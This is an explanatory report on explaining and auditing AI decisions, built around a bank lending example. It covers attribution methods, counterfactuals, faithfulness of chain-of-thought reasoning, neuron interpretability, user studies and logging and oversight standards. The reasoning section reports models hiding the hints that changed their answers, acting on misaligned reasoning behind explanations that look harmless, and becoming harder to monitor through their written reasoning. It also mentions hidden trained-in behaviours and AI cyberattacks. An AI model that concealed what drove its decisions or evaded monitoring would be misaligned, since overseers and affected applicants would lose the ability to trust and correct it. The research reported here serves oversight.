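A counterfactual explanation describes an altered input for which the model would have made a different decision, ideally one as close as possible to the original. Suppose the bank approves applicants at a probability of 0.50 or above. The same applicant has a probability of 0.40 and pays €900 a month on existing debts. The bank reruns the model with different figures and finds that at €600 the probability would be 0.52. It can then write, "If your monthly debt payments had been €600 instead of €900, we would have approved the loan."

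The applicant could not have learned this from the Shapley values. A contribution of −0.175 measures how much the debt lowered the score compared with the starting point, not how much debt the applicant would have to repay. A higher income might also help, even though income's contribution was already positive. If raising monthly income from €2,500 to €3,200 brought the probability to 0.51, that would be an equally valid counterfactual.

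Unlike Shapley values, which explain the model's score, a counterfactual explains the decision the bank made with that score. If the bank raised its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60, the applicant's Shapley values would stay at +0.075 and −0.175 because the model's output would be the same. But debt payments of €600 would no longer be low enough for approval.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found the same difference in real data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. For four loans that the system denied, SHAP assigned weights to the features, but an applicant could not tell from the weights what would have to change to get the loan. The counterfactuals for one of these loans listed sets of features whose values were too high or too low for the system to grant credit.

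Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. A decision often has many, and the bank chooses which to send. Some are useless, such as advice to be ten years older. Short ones are easier to follow, and *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) describes ways of weighting features so that fewer need to change. However, a bank could also choose weights that avoid ever mentioning a postcode. A counterfactual also describes the model at the time of the decision, so an applicant who pays off the debt may still be refused if the bank has since retrained the model.

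A counterfactual is usually more useful to a refused applicant. A developer looking for a fault, or an auditor who suspects discrimination, would probably learn more from contributions across many applications. Neither method shows that the decision was right, and separate tests are needed to check whether the reported contributions faithfully describe a large network.

### Language models and agents

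Unlike the lending model, which takes a fixed set of facts and returns one number, a large language model takes text of almost any length and generates a reply piece by piece. TS 6254 formally covers such models, since it counts a sentence or an image as a "decision". Its catalogue also includes systems that generate a rationale as an extra output, as a chatbot does when asked to explain an answer. But that rationale may only be a justification in the specification's sense.

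In their 2021 NIST report, Phillips and colleagues said they knew of no system that could discuss its explanations with a person and ask questions in return. Chatbots can now do this easily.

Feature attribution fits language models poorly. The features are words or parts of words (tokens), so a long loan file may contain thousands of them, and a high weight on the word "overdraft" does little to explain why a three-paragraph assessment reached its conclusion. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, recommends that explanations also cover how the model generated its text and how it tends to fail. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses explanations of single outputs alongside mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability may help researchers find the real causes of an output, but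 turning its results into a letter that an applicant could use would take much more work.

Agents are harder to explain because they carry out a task over many steps and use other software. Suppose the bank's agent requests a credit report, receives the file of somebody with the same name, summarises it and sends the debt figure to the lending model. The Shapley value for debt would correctly show that debt lowered the score, but not that the debt was somebody else's, because that mistake happened two steps earlier, outside the model that the method explains.

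*From Features to Actions* (2026) compared explanations for single predictions with explanations for agents. It found that SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings of features for single predictions, but argues that agents need explanations of the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions, tied to evidence from the run. Researchers have yet to agree on how to judge such explanations. According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), they can't yet compare methods consistently across agents, partly because the agents' records differ in structure. The paper proposes a common format for instructions, tool use, memory and the other parts of a run.

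Explanations of single decisions also miss changes between versions of a model. If a supplier updates the language model that summarises loan files, the bank may start refusing people it would have accepted a week earlier, while still giving a plausible reason in every letter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) calls for new standards that would document what changed in a model's behaviour, when and why, and which interventions would reverse it. TS 6254 includes re-evaluation among the stages of a system's life, so a later edition could add this without much restructuring. It would be harder to extend its definition of a rationale from the causes of one decision to the causes of a difference between two models.

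## Are explanations accurate, and do they help people?

Rules that call for explanations are based on the assumptions that an explanation accurately describes what the model did and that it helps people make decisions or catch errors. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that neither is reliably true.

### Measuring fidelity

The most direct test of an explanation method uses a model that researchers already understand. Suppose the bank builds a scorecard in which debt counts twice as much as income and years at an address count for nothing, then runs the method on it as if it were a black box. If the method ranks years at an address near the top, it is wrong. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that researchers usually don't know the true importance of each feature in the complex models that most need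 explaining. A method that works on a scorecard may still fail on a neural network.

Testers can also check an explanation by changing the inputs. If the explanation ranks debt as the most important feature, replacing the applicant's debt with an average figure should change the score more than replacing any other feature. This test only requires running the model, but the altered applications may be unrealistic. An unemployed applicant with an average salary resembles nobody in the training data, so that score may reveal little about how the model scores real applicants.

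The "Remove and Retrain" test checks an explanation by retraining the model without the features the explanation ranked highest. If those features mattered, the new model should be much less accurate. However, it may rely on substitutes. If a bank removed postcodes from its loan model, for example, the new model might predict defaults almost as well from rent and commuting costs, which indicate the neighbourhood. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the original model had ignored postcodes. The test also requires access to the model and its training data, which outsiders often lack.

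The behavioural accuracy that TS 6254 defines is easier to measure, but a simple rule can match a model's decisions without matching its reasons.

### When methods disagree

Without a reliable test, data scientists tend to compare several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

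Krishna and colleagues turned such complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* features in two explanations. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal, with a plus sign for features that favoured approval:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Postcode (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Postcode (−) | Debt (−) |
| 4 | Missed payments (−) | Years in job (+) |

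Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Only income qualifies, so it is 0.25. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, which are debt and postcode, so it is 0.50. Signed rank agreement requires both the same position and the same sign. No feature meets both conditions, so it is zero. The other two measures compare the order of features that the user selects, such as whether both methods rank income above debt.

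The bank would tell the applicant that debt was the main problem if it used method A, but it would have to mention the postcode if it used method B.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 features each, than about criminal defendants described by seven, possibly because more features leave more room for differences. Disagreement for a neural network was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Disagreement was severe on news articles, where every word is a feature, with rank agreement mostly below 0.1. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a feature agreement of 0.95.

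LIME and SHAP calculate different things, so their lists may both be accurate even when they disagree. The bank still has to choose one for its letter, and practitioners seem to have no good way of choosing. When Krishna and colleagues showed a second group pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no solution. A bank could exploit this by picking whichever method rarely puts postcodes first.

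*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare the bank from choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong. The stable rankings in *From Features to Actions* suggest that the problem may be milder for some models than it looked in 2022, though a stable ranking can also be wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead judges an explanation by how much it could improve somebody's decision.

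A company can also make its explanations look acceptable while its model relies on something else.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, even though the model produces it while working on the question. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

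In the bank's case, a hint might be a note in the loan file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model changes its recommendation from approval to refusal, but its reasoning covers only income and debt. A loan officer who read that reasoning would find a sensible justification but would not learn that the note had changed the result.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases. The large gap for the same model suggests that the rate depends heavily on the questions, the hints and the rules for deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. A supplier that quoted a single figure would therefore tell the bank little about how the model handles loan files. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning omitted the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

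In other tests, researchers working with Claude models cut the model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious inserted mistake, it probably did not depend on that part of the text.

Planted hints and edits are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to standard questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether Anna earns more than Ben, and yes again when asked whether Ben earns more than Anna. If it supports each answer with a different plausible argument, at least one argument is a rationalisation. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

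The explanation a customer sees may omit even more than the model's reasoning text does. In experiments with extreme hints, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models could act on misaligned reasoning and then give explanations that looked harmless. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies the same kind of gap between the thinking text and the final answer in open-weight models. A bank that kept only the final answer might therefore lose the more informative text.

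Written reasoning can still be useful, especially when a task is too hard to complete without writing down the steps. But newer models need to write down less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI similarly found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

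### Reading individual neurons

Researchers can examine the network directly instead of relying on a model's own account. A neuron is a small unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text. For years many researchers thought individual neurons were unreadable because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. They usually trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate these mixed responses into clearer features. But the second model only approximates the first, so explanations based on it may also be inaccurate.

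Several results from 2026 suggest that the second model, the sparse autoencoder, may often be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so researchers could trace an output to a similarly small set of causes without the second model.

In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of them have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

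Some of the difference comes from better tools, and some from what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on where researchers set their thresholds, particularly for weak activations.

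The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model. The model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is probably easier to rule out than closely related text. The paper also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations from the network's expert layers raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9%, so an investigator could concentrate on the strongest activations.

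*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helped a model produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the texts that activate it, this neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases.

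Suppose the bank's language model summarises a loan file and labels the applicant "high risk". With access to the network, an investigator could find the neurons that contributed most to that phrase, read their descriptions and switch them off one at a time. If switching off a neuron that responds to the names of poor neighbourhoods made the phrase disappear, that would be much stronger evidence of a cause than a chatbot's explanation that it used only income.

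The method has practical limits. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a full explanation may be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a response to Cammarata, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect its neurons. These studies also concern language and image models, so they don't establish that anyone could read a lending network in the same way.

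### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, and few researchers check whether it does. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites another paper's finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validated explainability with humans.

One of the best-known studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate what New York apartments had sold for. The model had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

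Seeing a simple formula helped people anticipate the model's predictions, but it did not make them follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their estimates. Seeing the formula also made some mistakes harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who used a model tended to overestimate the price, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to the wrong prediction, even though the bathroom figure on their screen should have made the mistake easier to notice.

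The second experiment used typical US prices and produced much the same results. In later experiments, when people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than earlier participants had. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra detail had probably distracted people from the strange combination of rooms.

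The participants were members of the public, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd application anyway. Still, the remedies would be cheap for a bank to try. Officers could record their own view before seeing the score, and the software could flag unusual applications, in line with NIST's principle of knowledge limits.

A single experiment with apartments can't show how explanations affect people in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where people choose between categories. The results below are standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies between people.

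| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution, against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples, against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

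If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model with explanations would raise the average by about 5 points, but the explanations would account for less than 1 point of that. An officer who decided 200 applications would get one or two more right because of the explanations. A software company that compared its product only with unaided officers could easily credit the explanations with gains that came from the predictions.

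The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the table is weak evidence for preferring feature attribution. Effects also varied between studies. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of this inconsistency disappeared, but the average hardly changed. Explanations probably make little difference in most settings and a larger difference, for better or worse, in a few.

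*Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a reason for some of that variation. It reanalysed two earlier studies in which people used AI to judge text. When people tried to spot deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little, because they contained hardly any useful information that people didn't already have. By the same reasoning, a loan officer would gain little from an explanation that repeats the income and debts already on their screen, but one showing that the model had read a monthly salary as an annual one could change the decision.

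People also have to read an explanation for it to help, but participants in the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often spent little time on the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's advice, can reduce overreliance. That fits the apartment experiment in which people estimated the price first.

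Training people might help more than wording explanations better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn when they work with AI. Such learning is difficult in lending because a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### Contesting and investigating decisions

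Defenders of explanation requirements can reply that these experiments measure the wrong benefit. In most of them, people use a model to make a judgement and the researchers count correct answers. A refused loan applicant wants to find out whether the bank made a mistake and what they can do about it, not to predict defaults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator who asks why someone was denied a loan may have different needs from a manager who uses the model. Haag also limited the analysis to accuracy and excluded studies that gave people explanations only after they finished a task.

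If a loan applicant's file contained somebody else's debts, a letter that correctly gave debt as the reason for refusal would let the applicant spot the error at once. An experiment on loan officers would not measure that benefit, even if it were the main reason for sending the letter.

Investigators benefit similarly. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. These investigations often depend on finding out which circumstances drove a model's decisions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours that developers had trained into a model. But neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, so they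 may be more useful for working out why something happened than for routine screening.

This reply justifies requiring explanations only if they are accurate. A loan officer can ignore a misleading list of factors and rely on experience, but an applicant has nothing else to go on. If a refusal letter wrongly lists debts as the reason, the applicant may spend a year paying off loans and be refused again. An investigator who accepts the same letter will look for errors in the debt records and find none.

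Counterfactuals can be checked directly, an advantage that their poor result in Haag's analysis does not reflect. If the bank writes that it would have approved the loan with monthly debt payments of €600, an auditor can find out whether that is true by entering €600 and running the model again. This doesn't require agreement about how to divide a score among features, but the auditor does need the version of the model that made the decision and the exact inputs it used.

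## What must be recorded, and who answers for it?

An auditor can rerun a lending model only if the bank has kept it, and the result matters only if somebody has to act on it. Accountability therefore requires a named person or organisation with a duty, a record of what happened, somebody entitled to examine that record, and consequences for failure. In the earlier example, a senior officer's job depended on the bank's lending decisions, but the bank had not kept the records needed to check them.

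The main documents supply different parts of this chain:

| Document | Who has the duty | Record | Who can examine it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging (draft) | Provider | Automatic logs | Authorities and the provider | None of its own |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging (final draft) | The organisation | Log entries, with reasons for what it logs | Whoever the access rules admit | None |
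| prEN 18229-3, human oversight (draft) | People designated to oversee the system | Documents on oversight measures | Not its main subject | Staff can override or reverse a decision |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Roles that management assigns | Policies, assessments, audit results | Internal auditors, and a certifier if the organisation hires one | Corrective action; loss of the certificate |
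| EN 18286, quality management | Provider, through assigned roles | Quality system documents | Auditors, approved outside assessors, authorities | Corrective action |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Roles the organisation defines | Recommended documentation | Nobody by right | None |
| Commitment 8, EU code for general-purpose AI | Holders of four responsibilities | Safety and Security Framework | Assurance staff and the EU's AI Office | None of its own |

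Standards bodies can't fine anyone, so serious consequences have to come from contracts or the law.

### The European draft on logging

Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. Banks must also keep records under financial law. But a company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them before a customer complained in March about a decision made the previous June.

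CEN-CENELEC drafted prEN 18229-1 to turn the logging duty into detailed requirements. The May 2026 draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances over time, including an expected change that does not happen. Events include a new sensor reading, a fall in accuracy, a change in security status and a loan officer's failure to carry out a scheduled review. Almost everything a computer does would qualify, so the provider needs criteria for choosing which events to log.

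The system's logging must serve four purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- letting deployers monitor the system in operation
- meeting special requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd

Suppose a software company supplies the bank's model. A sudden fall in approvals for one group of applicants could indicate a risk. An unplanned update that let the model score business loans could be a substantial modification, because it would change the system's intended purpose. The supplier might compare error rates across all the banks using the model, while this bank might look for a jump in its own refusal rate from 30% to 45% in a week.

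The law is much more specific about what biometric systems must log than about what lending systems must log. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the minimum contents of a biometric log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for lending, so the supplier has to work out what to log from the risks it identifies. Two lenders could therefore keep very different records and both conform.

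The European draft limits this freedom with a table of traceability levels. The provider examines the characteristics of each hazardous situation it has identified, and the table sets additional requirements for them. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must make sure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. A bank's wrongful refusal can cause irreversible harm if the applicant loses a house to another buyer before the bank reverses the decision. Discrimination may also take a long time to detect. If only 20 people from a small group apply each month, the bank may need a year of decisions to distinguish a difference in refusals from chance.

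The draft's definition of harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected knows about it. An applicant could therefore be harmed without learning that their postcode had counted against them in the model.

The definition of traceability is narrower. In the context of Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition mentions neither the bank nor the applicant. A system could also pass both checks without its logs showing whether a particular refusal was correct, because a model that received somebody else's debts and processed them as designed would still have operated in conformity.

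The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN put out for enquiry alongside the international vote, includes continual reassessment in its requirements for choosing which events to log. This is because developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is important changes as users, conditions and connected systems change. For instance, the bank might at first type in debt figures from documents the applicant provides. If it later uses an AI agent to fetch credit reports, it should start logging whose report the agent received.

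### The international standard underneath

The European draft standard on logging cites ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and the draft on risk management as normative references, which means that some of their content counts as part of its own requirements. A supplier who read only the finished logging standard could not claim conformity with it.

Smith describes this as a deliberate division of labour. Under the Vienna Agreement, in operation since 1991, ISO and CEN avoid developing parallel standards. Here, ISO and IEC provide the technical foundation, and the European committee adapts it to the AI Act. A delay at the international level can therefore hold up the European standard too. Standard 24970 reached the final draft in June, and ISO and IEC do not appear to have published it since.

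The 2025 draft makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to detect and log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory. It must also explain any limits that privacy or computing resources impose. Logging can slow a system down and increase the resources it needs, so a requirement to record everything would be wasteful.

Three kinds of event can trigger an entry. The first occurs in normal operation, such as a user's request or a software error. The second occurs when automated monitoring detects possible bias, an input unlike those the system was designed for, or drift in the model. The third is an act of human oversight, such as a loan officer overruling a recommendation.

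### Reconstructing one refusal

Under the international draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, the source, the type of event, the data and an indicator of severity. Neither logging draft prescribes entries for a loan, but the bank would need entries like the following to reconstruct the case of the applicant with somebody else's debts. Each would carry the same application number.

| Time | Source | Event | Data |
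|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 10:02:11 | Website | Application received | Name, date of birth, stated monthly income of €2,500 |
| 10:02:14 | AI agent | Credit report received | Report number, name and date of birth on the report, monthly debt payments of €900 |
| 10:02:15 | Lending model | Score produced | Model version 3.2, all inputs, probability of approval 0.40 |
| 10:02:15 | Decision software | Refusal recommended | Cut-off of 0.50 |
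| 10:02:16 | Monitoring software | Input check completed | No unusual values; dates of birth not compared |
| 14:20:37 | Loan officer 118 | Recommendation confirmed | File open for 40 seconds; no inputs changed |
| 14:21:05 | Letter software | Refusal sent | Copy of the letter, which gives debt as the reason |
| 26 June, 17:00:00 | Review schedule | Second review missed | Name of the responsible team |

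When the customer complains in March, an investigator can compare the two dates of birth and see that the credit report belongs to somebody else. The investigator can then correct the debt figure and rerun version 3.2 to see whether the bank would have approved the loan. Searching for other applications with mismatched dates of birth can also identify people who never complained.

Several of these entries come from outside the lending model. The model's own inputs would show the €900 but not whose debt it was. The international draft allows logs to come from connected systems and human users, and requires logging functions to link entries where this is relevant, technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. The supplier can build logging into its model, but the bank would probably have to connect the other sources.

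The investigator needs an archived copy of version 3.2 as well as its number. The log should also include the cut-off, because a score of 0.40 would have led to approval with a cut-off of 0.35.

Such a log contains a lot of personal information. The international draft allows companies to remove details that identify people, which makes sense when a supplier pools logs from many banks to improve its product. But if the bank removed the names, dates of birth and application numbers from its only copy, it could no longer investigate this complaint. The bank could instead keep a restricted copy with those details for disputes and send the supplier a copy without them.

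VDE reports that under the international draft, the organisation sets the rules on who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties need permission and must guarantee to store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The draft has separate sections on access for third parties, AI users and AI providers, but none for people affected by decisions. It does mention "user redress" as one possible objective of logging, which the European draft's four purposes do not include. A refused applicant would still need a right under other rules, such as data protection law, to see the log entries.

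### People who can intervene

Human oversight is supposed to let people change a decision, not just reconstruct it afterwards from a log. The contents of CEN-CENELEC's European draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, group the measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.

The right choice depends partly on how quickly someone would have to act, which the draft covers in a section on reaction time. A driverless car may need a response within a second, but the bank usually has days. It could review a sample of refusals each week and send unusual applications to an officer immediately. Continuous monitoring might suit the bank's overall refusal rate better than individual loans. Another section covers cases where intervening in real time is not technically feasible.

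The draft also covers overload. An officer who must confirm 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks, and will probably start approving whatever the screen recommends. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias, and the draft has sections on awareness of it and testing for it. A bank could run such a test by inserting 50 applications with known errors into the officers' queue. If officers caught only ten, having a person confirm each decision would provide little protection.

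The system should let designated staff disregard an output, override it, reverse it or put the system into a safe state. At the bank, an officer might ignore a score, approve a loan that the model would refuse, withdraw a refusal already sent, or pass all new applications to human staff. These powers come closer to helping the applicant than anything in the logging drafts, but they belong to the bank's staff, who may have no reason to use them if nobody complains.

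The AI Act also gives deployers duties. VDE lists following the supplier's instructions, putting oversight measures in place, making sure input data are relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. This partly settles the earlier dispute in which the bank blamed its supplier and the supplier blamed the bank's data. The supplier answers for building a system that can log and that people can oversee, and the bank answers for how it uses the system, including the inputs it controls. The draft oversight standard has rules for measures that the supplier leaves to the deployer. It also limits how much risk may remain, so a supplier should not be able to sell a dangerous product and just tell the bank to be careful. CEN-CENELEC may still change the wording, because the German enquiry ended only in October.

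### Certifying the organisation

None of these measures lasts long unless someone at the bank or its supplier is responsible for maintaining them. An organisation assigns that responsibility through a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and checks it uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, and it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it.

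Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank's management would define which activities its AI management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks to the bank and the effects on people such as applicants, then choose measures to address them. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on event logs. The bank may leave out a control but must justify the omission. It must also carry out internal audits, have management review the results, and correct failures.

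The bank can follow all this without telling anyone, or it can hire a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. A national accreditation body can assess the certification body against these standards and withdraw its accreditation. This adds a second chain of accountability, in which the certification body answers to the accreditation body.

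This kind of certification assesses the bank's procedures, but it is easily mistaken for approval of its lending model. Suppose the bank requires staff to test every new model for differences between groups, document the results and get a manager's signature. The staff find that the model refuses good borrowers from one group twice as often as good borrowers from other groups. They document the gap, and the manager accepts it. An auditor could find that everyone had followed the procedure, and the bank could keep its certificate even though the model was still unfair.

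Auditors also work from samples. If the bank has 40 AI systems and the auditor picks five at random to examine closely, the lending model has a one-in-eight chance of being among them. A product tester would instead run test applications through the lending model, compare the error rates and check whether each decision produced complete log entries.

Product tests have the opposite weakness. A careless supplier might produce one good model, pass the test and then release a faulty update a month later. A working management system should catch the fault before release, or at least detect it afterwards, so the bank has reason to ask its supplier for both kinds of evidence. To prevent confusion between the two, ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a company from putting a management-system certification mark on a product or using it in a way that implies the product itself conforms.

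### Quality as compliance with the law

EN 18286 is also a management-system standard, but it is for providers, and it defines quality differently from most of its predecessors. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), quality means meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also considers customers' expectations. The difference matters in lending because the customer is the bank. A model could satisfy the bank by refusing anyone who might be expensive to serve, while violating applicants' rights.

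The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system, but the Act contains no detailed standard for one, as Lagonsin (2026) points out in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*. EN 18286 provides one. Its final scope states that it is primarily for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service. CEN did not include that wording in the scope of the 2025 draft. A bank that bought its model would normally leave this standard to the supplier, but a bank that built a model for its own lending would be a provider, because the draft counts putting an in-house system to use as putting it into service.

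The 2025 draft requires the provider to define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system the quality system covers. Top management must make somebody responsible for ensuring that risk management addresses health, safety and fundamental rights. A specific role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that control risks. The provider may outsource work, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the work complies, so the bank's supplier could not excuse a biased model by blaming the contractor who prepared the training data.

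CEN-CENELEC also specified that the provider must write the documentation for auditors and keep it available to authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments approve to assess conformity. The provider must control versions, have suitable staff approve changes, and keep documents about each system for at least the system's lifetime. The provider defines that lifetime, but must keep the documents longer if the law requires it.

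The quality system's documentation must be common to all the AI systems it covers. An authority could learn from it how the supplier is supposed to test models, but would need the product documentation and the logs to find out why the bank refused a particular applicant.

The draft does give applicants an indirect way to complain to the supplier. It defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the applicable rules or has caused harm, and doesn't limit complaints to paying customers. Serious incidents include violations of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so if a refused applicant's letter revealed unlawful discrimination, the supplier might have to report the case as a serious incident. Corrective action means removing the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again, so reversing one refusal would not be enough. All this depends on the bank passing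 the letter on to the supplier.

### Two frameworks for managing risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses similar topics but has no requirements or certificates. It groups its recommended outcomes into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, "map" covers the system's context and possible effects, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks. Under "govern", organisations document who is responsible for what, and senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks.

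The framework covers the refused applicant's situation more fully than either logging draft does. One outcome under "measure" is that end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against a system's results, and that the organisation uses this feedback to evaluate the system. A bank that followed this advice would open an appeals desk and count successful appeals as evidence about its model, but no one outside the bank could use the framework to demand an appeal.

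Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is narrower. It applies to companies that sign the code's safety chapter and provide the most capable models, and it concerns systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework:

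| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks | The executive in charge of developing the model |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the measures are adequate | The head of internal audit |

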